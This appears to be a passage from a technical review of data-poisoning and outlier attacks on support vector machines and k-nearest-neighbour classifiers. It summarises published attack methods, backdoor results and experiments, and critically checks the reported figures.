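A polynomial kernel is unbounded too, and Zhao and colleagues show that the number of outliers needed is at most the number of dimensions in its feature space. For a second-degree kernel on two features, that number is six, however large the training set. For a bounded kernel they prove a lower limit instead. With the hinge loss and an RBF kernel, the angular breakdown point is at least

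δ / (4(1 + M + 1/√λ))

where M is an assumed cap on the size of the intercept. The gap δ is the difference in the clean objective between the best classifier and the best one that counts as broken down. If λ and δ stay fixed, this share does not shrink as the data set grows.

The guarantee is weak in practice. In the twenty-point set with C = 1, it comes to about 3%, or less than one point. It also depends on how the user sets the penalty C. If C stays fixed while n grows, λ = 1/(2nC) shrinks and so does the guaranteed share, although the guaranteed number of points still grows roughly as √n.

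### The settings that change the damage

With a linear kernel, lowering C can fail completely as a defence against outliers. C caps each point's coefficient, so a low value limits the outlier's contribution, but it scales down the clean points' contributions just as much. In the twenty-point set, the weight reverses at R = 20 for every C, and with C = 0.1 it starts to fall at R = 10 instead of 19.

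For an RBF kernel, C does limit the damage. If no added point can change a score by more than C, the attacker needs at least |f(x)|/C points to change the prediction for x. In the twenty-point set with C = 0.1, the negative class has a score of −0.98, so the attacker needs at least ten points, and ten positive points at −1 are enough. With C = 1, the formula gives a minimum of only one point, but the attacker still needs ten.

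Users often choose C by testing several values on held-out training data. If those data include the attacker's points, the attack can also change C. *Total Stability of SVMs and Localized SVMs* (Köhler and Christmann, 2021) analyses what happens when the data, the penalty and the kernel all change slightly at once. This analysis fits small contaminations better than an attack that makes the user choose a C ten times larger.

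Adding an intercept changes how the SVM fails. Biggio and colleagues explain that an SVM with an intercept must satisfy Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0, so the coefficients of the positive and negative points have equal totals. In the twenty-point set with C = 1, an outlier at −R has no effect up to R = 18. Between R = 18 and R = 19, the solution is w = 19 − R and b = R − 18, and from R = 18.5 the SVM misclassifies all ten negative points. From R = 19, w is 0 and b is 1, so the SVM classifies every input as positive.

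With the intercept, half of the clean points are still classified correctly instead of none, but the failure starts slightly sooner. False labels inside a class also become more effective, because the intercept lets the scores at −1 and +1 vary separately. Ten positive points added at −1 are enough to make the linear SVM predict positive everywhere, the same number as for the RBF kernel.

A bounded kernel also helps control the intercept. Kanamori and colleagues analyse a modified SVM that ignores a preset share of the worst-fitting training points. When the kernel is bounded, the conditions that keep the rest of the function within limits do the same for the intercept, except in a borderline case. For unbounded kernels, they need an extra condition to prove the same protection.

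Feature scaling can restore a limit to the linear kernel. If every feature must lie between 0 and 1, a point with d features has a length of at most √d, which is 28 for a 784-pixel image. This limit reduces the effect a single outlier can have, but Biggio and colleagues still found individual images within the permitted pixel range that raised an SVM's error several-fold. Dividing each example by its length gives a tighter limit, because every point then has length 1. In the twenty-point set, this turns an outlier at −R into an ordinary mislabelled point at −1, which has no effect on the linear SVM.

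Min-max scaling with a range taken from contaminated data can ruin an SVM as well as kNN. Suppose the attacker adds a correctly labelled negative point at −21. Without scaling, the point lies on the correct side of the boundary, beyond the margin, and has no effect. Scaling moves it to 0, the clean negative class to 0.91 and the positive class to 1. Separating the two classes by the full margin now requires a weight of 22 and a penalty of 242, while the losses from leaving them unseparated total only about 20. With C = 1 and an intercept, the SVM therefore predicts negative for every clean point. Raising C above about 24 restores the correct boundary, so a user who tunes C on clean held-out data could recover from the attack.

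### Which outliers matter

Distance alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an outlier is dangerous for an SVM. In *An Outlier Map for Support Vector Machine Classification*, Debruyne (2009) plots the training points on a map whose vertical axis shows how unusual each point is within its labelled class. Debruyne draws lines through pairs of points in the class, projects the whole class onto each line, and measures how far the point lies from the median in units of the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect. The largest of these distances is the point's outlyingness, which can be calculated for any kernel.

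The horizontal axis shows the point's score under an SVM trained only on the more typical half of each class. The other half is excluded because an SVM trained on all the points might already have moved its boundary to fit the outliers, which would then look correctly classified.

A distant point on its correct side appears high on the map, on the same side as its class. It has no effect on a linear SVM unless scaling spreads its effect to other points. A distant point on the wrong side appears equally high, but among the scores of the other class. This is the outlier that can turn a linear boundary. A mislabelled point inside the other class also has a score on the wrong side, but it is only moderately outlying and contributes no more to a linear SVM than its neighbours do.

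Gene measurements from 49 breast tumours include two kinds of unusual sample. Three samples were extreme but correctly classified, and the original researchers had already rejected two of them because the laboratory measurement had failed. Two other samples were less extreme but had scores on the wrong side of the boundary. Two laboratory methods had disagreed about the class of each, and the labels in the data were probably wrong.

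Debruyne also simulated the most harmful kind of outlier. Each class had 25 points with 1,000 features, and the class means differed by 0.18 in every feature. Debruyne added four outliers to each class, shifted by 3 in every feature towards the wrong side. These eight outliers equalled 16% of the clean set, or 14% of the combined set. A linear SVM trained on the combined set misclassified more than half of the test points. Small shifts in many features add up to a large distance. Along the line between the class means, the outliers were centred about 95 units from the origin, while the means were only about 5.7 units apart.

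## Experiments that search for the most damaging points or labels

Debruyne and Zhao and colleagues placed their outliers by hand. An attacker could do better by having a computer search for the most harmful position. For an SVM, this search is an optimisation problem with two levels. The inner level is ordinary training, which turns the clean data and the added point into a classifier. The outer level chooses the added point so that this classifier does as badly as possible on held-out data. If z is the position of the added point and f_z is the SVM trained with it, the attacker looks for the z that maximises

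L(z) = Σᵥ max(0, 1 − yᵥ f_z(xᵥ))

The sum is over a validation set of clean examples that the SVM does not train on. The attacker fixes the label of the added point in advance. The attack uses the hinge loss because it changes gradually as z moves. Counting errors would measure the damage more directly, but the count stays constant for most small movements of z and then jumps, so the attacker can rarely use it to decide which way to move z.

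The attacker has to retrain the SVM for each new position z. With two features, an attacker can try every position on a grid, but this is impossible with the 784 pixels of a small image. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) still describes poisoning as a two-level problem, and says simpler methods are appealing because solving that problem takes a lot of computation.

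### Predicting how the SVM will respond

In 2012, Biggio and colleagues used a gradient instead of trial and error to find the direction in which the validation loss rises fastest. They derived the gradient from the optimality conditions that every trained SVM satisfies. Under these conditions, a training point's coefficient is 0 if the point lies beyond the margin, between 0 and C if it lies on the margin's edge, and C if it violates the margin.

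Suppose the added point violates the margin, and the attacker moves it so slightly that no training point changes group. The coefficients at 0 and C then stay where they are. Only the intercept b and the coefficients of the points on the edge can change, and they must change in a way that keeps each of those points exactly on the edge. For every edge point i, this means

Σⱼ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) Δαⱼ + Δb = −C y_c ΔK(xᵢ, z)

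where j runs over the edge points, y_c is the label of the added point and Δ stands for a small change. Together with Σⱼ yⱼ Δαⱼ = 0, which keeps the coefficient totals of the two classes equal, this gives as many linear equations as unknowns. The solution therefore moves smoothly with z, and solving the equations shows how every validation score will change. Adding up the changes for the validation points that have a positive loss gives the gradient of L.

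The formula stops being valid when a training point moves from one group to another, so the search takes short steps of fixed length and updates the SVM after each one. It stops when the validation loss no longer rises noticeably. The search can't progress from a starting point beyond the margin, because that point has a coefficient of zero. Moving it slightly doesn't change the SVM, so the gradient is zero. Starting from a copy of a clean point with the wrong label usually avoids this problem.

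The kernel affects the gradient only through ΔK. For a linear kernel, K(xᵢ, z) changes at the rate xᵢ wherever z is, so the gain from moving z further out does not shrink with distance. For an RBF kernel, the rate is proportional to K(xᵢ, z)(xᵢ − z), which becomes negligible far from the data. With either kernel, the search produces actual feature values. Earlier attacks on non-linear classifiers worked only in the space that the kernel defines, where an attacker has no practical way to place a point.

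A gradient search can also miss the worst attack. Suppose a linear SVM with C = 1 and no intercept is used on the twenty-point set, and the search starts from a positive point at −1. Moving this point anywhere between −1 and −19 leaves the weight at 1, so the gradient is zero and the search stops immediately, even though a point at −21 would make the SVM misclassify all the clean data. The damage found this way is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

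### From two features to images of digits

Biggio and colleagues first tested the method on data with two features, where they could compare the added point's path with a map of the error for every position it could take. The classes were Gaussian clouds centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with a variance of 0.6 in each feature. Each class had 25 training points and 500 validation points, and C was 1. The added point started as a positive example with a negative label.

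With a linear kernel, the search had to stay in a box from −4 to 4 in each feature, because the loss has no upper limit and the point would otherwise have kept moving. The search ended at a corner of the box, an outlier about five standard deviations from both class centres in the second feature alone. With an RBF kernel, the search needed no box and stopped at a local maximum of the hinge loss, which also happened to have the highest classification error on the map.

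The second test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a linear SVM with C = 1. The SVM was trained on 100 images to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. The attacker had 500 validation images, and the test set contained about 2,000 further images of each digit. In the runs shown, adding one image, equal to 1% of the clean set, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The error was considerably lower at the first step of the search, when the added image was a mislabelled copy, so much of the increase came from the search.

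These runs show the method's best results, since each kept the most successful of five starting images. When Biggio and colleagues added several images without trying different starts, the attack images had to make up about 4–6% of the whole training set to reach the same error. The results also varied widely between random samples of the data.

Each harmful image came to resemble the class of its false label and did not look extreme. The copy of a 7 with the label 1 developed a straighter lower stroke, like that of a 1. The bottom of the 9 became rounder, like an 8, and a faint ring appeared around the 4, making it more like a 0. The resemblance could not be complete, because an image beyond the margin on its labelled side would have had no influence on the classifier.

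The range of the features explains much of the difference from the Gaussian test. In that test, the box extended far beyond the clean data, so the search could do more damage by moving to a corner. Pixels are limited to values that clean images already use, so an attacker has to do harm by combining many moderate values. But an image can look ordinary to a person and still be unusually far from its class by some numerical measure, and Biggio and colleagues did not report such distances.

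The small training set probably helped the attacker. The 100 clean images have 784 pixels each, so they leave the SVM's weights undetermined in most directions, and one added image can easily change the weights in those directions. One image would also be a far smaller share of a realistic training set. The experiment shows that a single point can be very harmful to a linear SVM, but not that it would raise the error to 15–20% in a system trained on a million examples.

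The attacker in these tests also knew all the training data and chose the label freely. Biggio and colleagues describe both assumptions as limitations. An attacker would also have to turn the computed features back into a real object. This is trivial with digits, because the features are the pixels, but a spammer would have to write an email that produces exactly the computed feature values.

### A shortcut without retraining

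For linear SVMs, an attacker can do similar damage without solving the two-level problem. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) placed mislabelled points where the other class is densest. Their method builds each point as a weighted combination of a few randomly chosen examples of that class, then adjusts the weights to increase the estimated density there. It doesn't train the SVM, and it needs only data similar to the training set.

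On MNIST, with 400 clean training images, the shortcut reduced accuracy about as much as the gradient search at C = 1 and sometimes more at C = 100. The shortcut took about 11 seconds to generate 100 points, which made up 20% of the training set once added, while the gradient search took 123 to 168 seconds. Both attacks did more damage at C = 100.

In a two-feature illustration, the position with the highest loss was far from the dense region where the shortcut places its points. The shortcut's points are therefore not the most harmful in theory, at least when the attacker has room to move outwards. In practice, they do enough harm that the attacker doesn't need full knowledge of the training data. However, the comparison mostly concerns large attacks, and in the twenty-point set a single point in the middle of the other class had no effect.

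The gradient search can be fairly weak against an RBF kernel when the points must stay within the range of the data. SecML's *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial for a security testing library, trains an RBF SVM on 100 points with two features, then adds 20 points found by the search. Accuracy falls from 94% to 88%. This is a single run on overlapping artificial classes, so it gives only a rough idea of the effect.

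### Searching for the worst labels

An attacker who can only relabel existing points must instead search for the most damaging set of labels to change. There are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 labels out of 200, and no known method finds the best choice efficiently in general. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) therefore compared four approximate searches in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*.

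The first search looks for false labels that the clean SVM fits badly but a retrained SVM could fit well. The second temporarily lets labels take values between the two classes and follows a gradient, much like the 2012 attack. The third tries to turn the SVM's weight vector as far as possible from its clean direction. The fourth, correlated clusters, starts from single label flips and builds sets of flips that do the most damage together. It retrains the SVM to check each candidate, and was often the most effective search but by far the slowest.

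Xiao and colleagues compared these searches with flipping the labels furthest from the decision boundary, those nearest to it, or random ones. For random flips, they kept the best of ten attempts. They used two artificial data sets with two features, one separable by a straight line and the other by a parabola. Each had 200 training and 800 test samples, and the attacker flipped 20 of the training labels, or 10%.

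The label flips found by search generally did more harm than any of the simple choices. The clearest case was an RBF SVM on the parabola data, where the error rose from 2.5% to 21.75%. A linear SVM on the same data already had a high error, since no straight line separates the classes, and the attacks could add little to it. According to earlier theory cited by Xiao and colleagues, an adversary who controls a fraction η of the labels can force an error of at least 2η in the worst case. For 10% of labels, that is 20%, close to the RBF SVM's 21.75%.

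Tests on real data gave similar results. Xiao and colleagues used five public data sets, each with 500 training and 500 test samples. When the attacker flipped 20% of the labels, the four searches raised the error close to 50%, which is no better than guessing between two equally common classes. With the simple choices, the error barely reached 30%.

### Why the furthest labels were not the best choice

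The furthest points are individually influential in a linear SVM, and flipping them worked rather well against the linear kernel, but choosing points by distance alone does not account for how the flips combine. If the correct weight vector points to the right, with the positive class on the right and the negative class on the left, flipping a distant positive point in the upper right pulls the weights to the left and downwards. Flipping a negative point in the upper left also pulls them to the left, but upwards, so the vertical effects cancel. The attacker can turn the boundary much further by flipping positive points in the upper right and negative points in the lower left, because both pull the weights downwards. The third search looks for such combinations by drawing a random line and favouring flips that are consistent with it.

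Flipping the labels of the points furthest from the boundary had little effect on an SVM with an RBF kernel, because a point deep inside a class usually has many correctly labelled neighbours that outweigh its false label. The searches instead flipped labels in visible groups, which can bend the boundary around a whole region.

Xiao and colleagues remark that their result seems to contradict the theory that recommends bounded kernels. That theory is correct, but it concerns points moved far away, and flipping labels does not move any points. Its guarantee is also too loose to help here. If the intercept is ignored, removing a point and adding it back with the other label can change an RBF score by up to 2C. For 20 flips with C = 1, the limit is 40, while clean scores are typically around 1.

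Xiao and colleagues add that a curved boundary may even be easier to damage, because it can bend to fit false labels. Their tests on real data cannot show whether this is true, because they chose C separately for each kernel by cross-validation, and the RBF kernel's value was 2 to 500 times larger in all five data sets. The RBF kernel's vulnerability may therefore come partly from its higher C.

### One point that plants a backdoor

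A single point can also give an attacker control over later predictions without noticeably lowering accuracy. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove this for linear classifiers with the hinge loss and no intercept. The attacker adds one positively labelled point of length r, in a random direction, to the training data. Adding a multiple of that point to any later input then makes the classifier predict positive.

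The twenty-point set shows how this works if it has a second feature that is always zero. With C = 1, adding one positive point at (0, 2) gives this feature a weight of 0.5 and leaves the other weight at 1. The prediction for every clean input stays the same. A negative input at (−1, 0) has a score of −1, but changing its second feature to 3 raises the score to 0.5.

In general, the clean data also use the attacker's direction a little, and the added point must be long enough to overcome their influence. Let R be the greatest length of any clean point, and let τ be a limit on the cosine of the angle between the random direction and any clean point. Along that direction, the n clean points can pull the weight vector by at most CnτR, while a point that violates the margin pulls it by Cr. The attack is certain to work if

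Cr(r − nτR) > 1

When there are many features, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most points, so τ can be small. If the clean data have no component along the chosen direction, as with a pixel that is always black, τ is zero. Any length above 1/√C is then enough, and predictions on clean inputs do not change. The attacker needs to know R, n, C, the training method and the range of the classifier's outputs, but does not need to see any individual training example.

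Otherwise, the required length grows with the size of the training set, and the point may be an obvious outlier. Much shorter points were enough in experiments. On a set of about 2,000 emails, both the added point and the later change to the input were shorter than the longest clean example, and the backdoor worked on every test input. Clean accuracy fell slightly in some of the experiments. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a defender could detect the point. The attacker must also be able to alter the inputs later, so the result does not show that one point can make a classifier fail on a large, ordinary test set.

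### Searches against k-nearest neighbours

kNN has no comparable gradient, because moving a training point slightly usually changes no votes, so the problem becomes geometric. *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld, 2022) considers an attacker who wants a particular set of inputs to receive a particular label. For 1-NN, each of these inputs is the centre of a ball that reaches to its nearest training point. An added point changes the prediction for every input whose ball contains it, so the best position is where the most balls overlap.

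Finding the best position is NP-hard, even for a single point and k = 1, so no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently when the number of features can grow. Vartanian and colleagues check which balls overlap in pairs, then in threes and so on, and keep the best position found when time runs out. For larger k, they place several copies of a point at the same position. They add further points one position at a time. If every step finds the best position, the result is at least (1 − 1/e)/⌈k/2⌉ of the best possible, or about 63% for k = 1 and 21% for k = 5.

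More features made the attack much stronger. On artificial Gaussian data with ten target inputs, the best single point captured fewer than three targets when the data had two features, but all ten when it had 32. This is another case of the hub effect. With 32 independent features, two random points are typically about 8 units apart, while the centre of the data is only about 5.7 units from each. A point near the centre, which has a false label but no extreme feature values, can therefore be closer to many inputs than their genuine neighbours are, unless the training set is very large.

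Vartanian and colleagues also attacked 1-NN on 10,000 MNIST images and on 6,000 smartphone recordings of human activities. Adding ten points (0.1% and 0.17% of the clean sets, respectively) changed the predictions for more than half of a pool of 50 inputs. Compressing the MNIST images to 32 features reduced the attacker's success by 12–26%, depending on the number of added points, and increased ordinary error by less than 1%. On the smartphone data, the same defence increased the error from 8.7% to 11.1%.

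These numbers cannot be compared with the MNIST results for the SVM, where the attacker tried to increase the error on thousands of images not used in the search. The attacker of 1-NN knew the 50 inputs in advance, and Vartanian and colleagues measured success on the same 50. They did not report how many other inputs the added points captured, or test larger values of k on these data.

Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, search for an attack on one prediction at a time. For most test inputs, their method either found a contamination of the training set that changes the prediction or proved that none exists. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* instead addresses the total number of errors, on a separate test set if required. One of its stated aims is to compare classifiers under nearly optimal attacks, but it reports no experiments.

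## Experiments that compare classifiers under the same contamination

Each search in the previous section targets one kind of classifier, so the results do not show whether kNN or the SVM is more fragile. A fair comparison requires training both on data with the same contamination. Paracha and colleagues attempted this with relabelled outliers, and their result for kNN seems to conflict with the proofs of its robustness.

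### Relabelled outliers in six classifiers

The attack relabels the points furthest from a stand-in model's decision boundaries, without adding new ones. Paracha and colleagues relabelled between 5% and 25% of the data and set aside a quarter of each data set for testing. Their stand-in for kNN used k = 5 with equal votes, and the one for the SVM used a cubic polynomial kernel with C = 3. The other four classifiers were a decision tree (which splits the data on one feature at a time), a random forest (which averages several trees), Gaussian naive Bayes (which fits a bell curve to each feature of each class) and a small neural network.

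The experiments used three data sets. IRIS contains four measurements of each flower and covers three species. MNIST has 70,000 handwritten digits in ten classes. The version of ISIC in this study has 603 images of skin lesions in four classes, with 20 features for each image.

In the 2025 journal version, Paracha and colleagues report that kNN and naive Bayes were the most affected classifiers, and that the decision tree and random forest were the most resilient. The table lists the accuracy losses on IRIS, in percentage points, that they state in the text.

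| Classifier | 15% relabelled | 25% relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 56.07 | 36.84 |
| kNN | 22.81 | 40.35 |
| Random forest | 17.52 | Not stated |
| Decision tree | 12.28 | 31.6 |
| SVM | Not stated | Not stated |
| Neural network | Not stated | Not stated |

Paracha and colleagues describe the SVM as not very sensitive to the attack. They plot its accuracy but give no figure for it in the text, where they rely on two measures that don't show how many predictions were wrong. The first is the ranking of features by their importance to the SVM, which they describe as intact except on ISIC. The second is a "margin score", which they say the attack barely changed. On IRIS, however, this score doubled from 0.005 to 0.01 with 10% of the labels changed, then fell to 0.001 with 15%.

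### How firm the ranking is

On IRIS, the ranking of the classifiers depends on a few test flowers. At 15% poisoning, kNN classified 13 fewer of the 57 test flowers correctly, the random forest 10 fewer and the decision tree 7 fewer. Another random split of the data could easily change this order, and Paracha and colleagues report no repeated runs. The naive Bayes results also point to large random variation, because its accuracy was about 37% with 15% of the labels changed but 56% with 25%.

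The size of the test set is also puzzling. Paracha and colleagues give IRIS 170 flowers, although the standard data set has 150. A quarter of 170 is about 43 and a quarter of 150 is about 38, so neither matches 57. In a separate table on the choice of k, twelve of the sixteen IRIS accuracies correspond to counts out of 38, so the two sets of results probably come from different splits. With 15% of the labels changed, that table shows a loss of 13.2 points for k = 3 and 5.4 for k = 5, whereas the headline loss is 22.81.

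The test labels may not have been clean either. According to the paper's text, only training points were relabelled, but the published algorithm relabels the points before splitting the data. In that order, some false labels would end up in the test set, and correct predictions for those points would count as errors.

The classifiers ranked differently on ISIC, where the supposedly resilient random forest lost more accuracy than the supposedly fragile kNN. With a quarter of the labels changed, the random forest fell from 87% to 61.25%, a loss of about 26 points. kNN fell to 63%, a loss of about 19 points if it started from the 82.1% that the table on k gives for k = 5.

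The six classifiers were also trained on different false labels, because the algorithm measures distance differently for each kind of model and so can select different points. For the SVM it uses the score f(x), which reflects distance from the decision boundary. For a decision tree it uses the depth a point reaches in the tree. For kNN it uses the distance from a point to the furthest of its nearest neighbours, which measures how isolated the point is. An isolated point can be close to the decision boundary if few examples lie between two classes. The attack on kNN may therefore have put false labels near the boundary while the attack on the SVM put them deep inside the classes.

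The attack can also concentrate on one class. When 10% of the IRIS labels changed, the probability that naive Bayes assigned to one species fell from 0.35 to 0.25. If these probabilities are the species' shares of the training data, as their values suggest, that species lost nearly 30% of its flowers to false labels. Such concentration especially harms kNN with a small k, because false labels are more likely to form a majority among a point's nearest neighbours.

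### How much depends on k

Paracha and colleagues also varied k, and this made a large difference on IRIS. The table shows the accuracy of kNN in per cent.

| Data set | Labels changed | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0% | 94.7 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| IRIS | 10% | 89.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 94.7 |
| IRIS | 15% | 81.6 | 92.1 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
| IRIS | 20% | 78.9 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
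| MNIST | 0% | 98.2 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| MNIST | 10% | 92.4 | 96.5 | 96.8 | 96.5 |
| MNIST | 15% | 89.4 | 90.9 | 94.5 | 96.0 |
| MNIST | 25% | 85.3 | 76.1 | 83.7 | 87.5 |
| ISIC | 0% | 80.8 | 82.1 | 70.2 | 77.5 |
| ISIC | 10% | 77.5 | 77.5 | 66.9 | 74.2 |
| ISIC | 15% | 76.2 | 74.2 | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| ISIC | 25% | 76.8 | 74.1 | 64.9 | 74.2 |

With 20% of the IRIS labels changed, kNN lost 15.79 percentage points of accuracy at k = 3 (six test flowers) and 2.76 at k = 15 (about one). The smaller loss at k = 15 agrees with the proofs that a larger k tolerates more corrupted points, though the exact size of each loss means little with so few test flowers.

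The MNIST results seem to contradict this pattern, because k = 5 did much worse than k = 3 with 25% of the labels changed, but this is probably a copying error. The twelve MNIST values for k = 5, 10 and 15 match, to two decimal places, those for the CTU-13 network traffic data set in an earlier paper by the same group, *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning* (Paracha, Arshad and colleagues). The values for k = 3 differ. On CTU-13, accuracy at the highest poisoning level rises steadily from 72.0% at k = 3 to 87.5% at k = 15. Paracha's 2025 doctoral thesis, *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, repeats both tables unchanged.

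The ISIC results provide little evidence about the effect of k. At the highest poisoning level, accuracy fell by 3.97 percentage points for k = 3 and 3.31 for k = 15, a difference of one image in a test set of 151. The largest class also makes up about 76% of the data, so a classifier that always predicted that class would do about as well as most of these kNN models.

### Random flips on larger data sets

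The earlier paper gives better evidence about k, because most of its data sets are far larger. Its four security data sets have two classes each and range from 1,367 examples in BotDroid to 692,703 in CIC-IDS-2017. Paracha and colleagues flipped labels at random instead of choosing outliers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy kNN lost with 25% of the labels flipped.

| Data set | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
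|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotDroid | 28.3 | 26.0 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| CTU-13 | 25.8 | 21.4 | 13.3 | 9.0 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 17.1 | 14.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 26.1 | 21.5 | 12.4 | 9.0 |

On every data set, kNN lost less accuracy with each increase in k. With 10% of the labels flipped, it lost between 1.6 and 3.4 points at k = 3 but less than 0.1 at k = 15. On clean data, raising k from 3 to 15 lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on CIC-IDS-2017 and by at most 1.3 on the others.

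The losses at 25% are larger than random label errors would predict. If all of an input's neighbours truly belong to one class and each has a 25% chance of a false label, the majority vote is wrong for 16% of inputs at k = 3, 10% at k = 5 and 2% at k = 15. If the chance is one third, these figures rise to 26%, 21% and 9%, which almost exactly match the losses on CTU-13 and CIC-IDS-2017. The training sets may therefore have contained more false labels than the stated 25%. This would not affect the comparison between values of k, as long as the same labels were used for every k.

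The choice of k can also reverse a ranking of classifiers, so a claim that kNN is fragile means little without the value of k. Paracha and colleagues call the random forest the most resilient of their classifiers and kNN one of the most vulnerable. With 15% of the BotDroid labels flipped, the random forest lost 5.2 points. kNN lost more than that at k = 3 (13.8 points) and k = 5 (6.8), but less at k = 15 (2.2). On UNSW-NB15, kNN lost 7.4 points at k = 3 and 0.7 at k = 15, while the random forest lost 8.5 and the decision tree 15.0.

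The results for the SVM are much less reliable. Paracha and colleagues conclude that random flips barely affect it, but they also describe a fall of 35.14 points on CIC-IDS-2017 as the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 25%. Recall (the share of attacks detected) and false alarms both rose at the same time. The classifier was evidently predicting "attack" far more often, much as an SVM with an intercept can end up assigning every input to one class.

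This fall may not be the SVM's own result. Paracha and colleagues report the same 35.14-point loss for naive Bayes, and they give the two classifiers identical attack success rates for all 20 combinations of data set and poisoning level. Two such different methods are very unlikely to agree that closely, so one set of results was probably copied from the other. Some of the success rates are negative, which is impossible for a share of misclassified examples, and Paracha prints the same numbers in the thesis without the minus signs.

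### What the classifier itself contributes

The twenty-point set shows a difference caused by the classifiers themselves. If the attacker relabels four of the ten positive points at +1 as negative (20% of the data), a linear SVM with C = 1 still predicts positive there, with or without an intercept, because the six correct labels outweigh the four false ones in its total loss.

kNN counts only k of the ten labels. If it breaks ties at random, it picks three of the ten points for each prediction at k = 3, and at least two of them have false labels a third of the time. The error rate at +1 is 33% for k = 3, 26% for k = 5 and 17% for k = 7. At k = 9 it is zero, because four false labels cannot win a vote among nine.

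The linear SVM therefore has an advantage against scattered false labels, because it fits its boundary using all the training examples. kNN gains the same advantage as k grows, but the size of the data set limits k. IRIS has about 37 training flowers of each species after a quarter of the data is set aside, so k = 15 already equals 40% of a species' training examples. In CIC-IDS-2017, 15 neighbours are a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands of examples.

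A linear SVM is also less able to fit false labels than kNN with a small k. A compact group of false labels inside a large class causes errors in kNN, but a straight boundary cannot enclose the group without misclassifying many other points. An SVM with a narrow RBF kernel and a high C can enclose it, and the kernel then matters more than the choice between kNN and the SVM. Xiao and colleagues also found that the kernel changed the effect of flipping the labels of the furthest points. Paracha and colleagues did not test relabelled outliers with different kernels, so their result applies at most to the cubic kernel they used.

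The kind of outlier affects the comparison just as much. Relabelling doesn't move any points, so it creates none further away than those in the clean data. The SVM's low sensitivity to relabelled outliers is therefore compatible with the proof that one distant point can break it. Adding distant points to both classifiers' training data could well reverse the ranking, since such points usually don't affect a kNN vote.

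### Injected outliers in intrusion detection

Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) tested outlier injection in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, but not on k-nearest-neighbour or support vector machine classifiers. They trained a random forest, gradient boosting (which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors), logistic regression and a neural network to recognise attacks on internet-connected devices such as cameras and industrial sensors, and tested them on three public data sets. They used four types of poisoning, including outlier injection, which they define as adding extreme or noisy values that distort the distribution of the features.

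The two tree-based classifiers kept their high performance on the Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT data sets, but logistic regression and the neural network lost a lot of precision and recall on CICIoT2023. Flipped labels did more damage overall, reducing accuracy by up to 40%.

The contrast between trees and logistic regression fits the theory. A decision tree splits each feature at a threshold, so moving an extreme value further out usually changes nothing. Logistic regression is the closest of the four classifiers to a linear SVM because its boundary is also linear. The proof by Zhao and colleagues that one distant point is enough covers both.

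The experiment is still weak evidence about the SVM. Wulnye and colleagues do not state what share of the data they poisoned, and they show the results for outlier injection only in a graph. They also don't say whether they injected the outliers before or after normalising the features. If they injected them before normalising and used min-max scaling, the distorted scaling could have caused part of the damage.

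Logistic regression was also the least accurate of these models on clean CICIoT2023 data, at 83.9% compared with 99.3% for the random forest. Its large loss under contamination may be partly because it already fitted the data badly.

### Contaminated data in anomaly detection

A direct comparison of kNN and an SVM with added points comes from anomaly detection rather than classification. A classifier learns from labelled examples of every class, whereas an anomaly detector learns only from examples of normal behaviour and scores how unusual each new observation is. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that the user chooses.

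Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors on sensor readings from a water-treatment test plant. After cleaning, the data contained 449,919 readings with 44 features, about 12% of them from periods when the plant was under attack. To contaminate the supposedly normal training data, they added attack readings equal in number to between 1% and 10% of the clean set, or at most 9.1% of the combined set. They chose these readings at random or by their closeness to the average normal reading. In a third test, they instead added small random noise to some of the normal readings, which had little effect.

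They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table shows the average clean score over three runs and the largest drop under any type and amount of contamination.

| Detector | Clean F1 | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| One-class SVM | 0.814 | 0.068 |
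| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

kNN started ahead of the SVM but fell to about 0.335 when randomly chosen attack readings equal to only 1% of the clean set entered the training data. Its worst score was about 0.20. A detector that raised an alarm for every reading would score slightly more, about 0.22. The local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, failed in a similar way. The isolation forest, which measures how quickly random splits separate a point from the rest, did not fail at all, but it had one of the lowest clean scores.

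These results do not carry over to kNN classification, because the kNN detector scores a new reading by its distance to the fifth-nearest training reading instead of taking a vote. Once the training data contains five readings similar to a new attack, that attack looks normal, however many correctly labelled attacks exist elsewhere.

The training portion contained about 277,000 normal readings and 38,000 attack readings, so 1% contamination means about 2,800 added readings. A kNN classifier would also keep the 38,000 attack readings with their correct labels. If the 2,800 falsely labelled copies were spread evenly among them, each neighbour of a typical attack reading would have about a 7% chance of carrying a false label. False labels would then form a majority among five neighbours only about 0.3% of the time.

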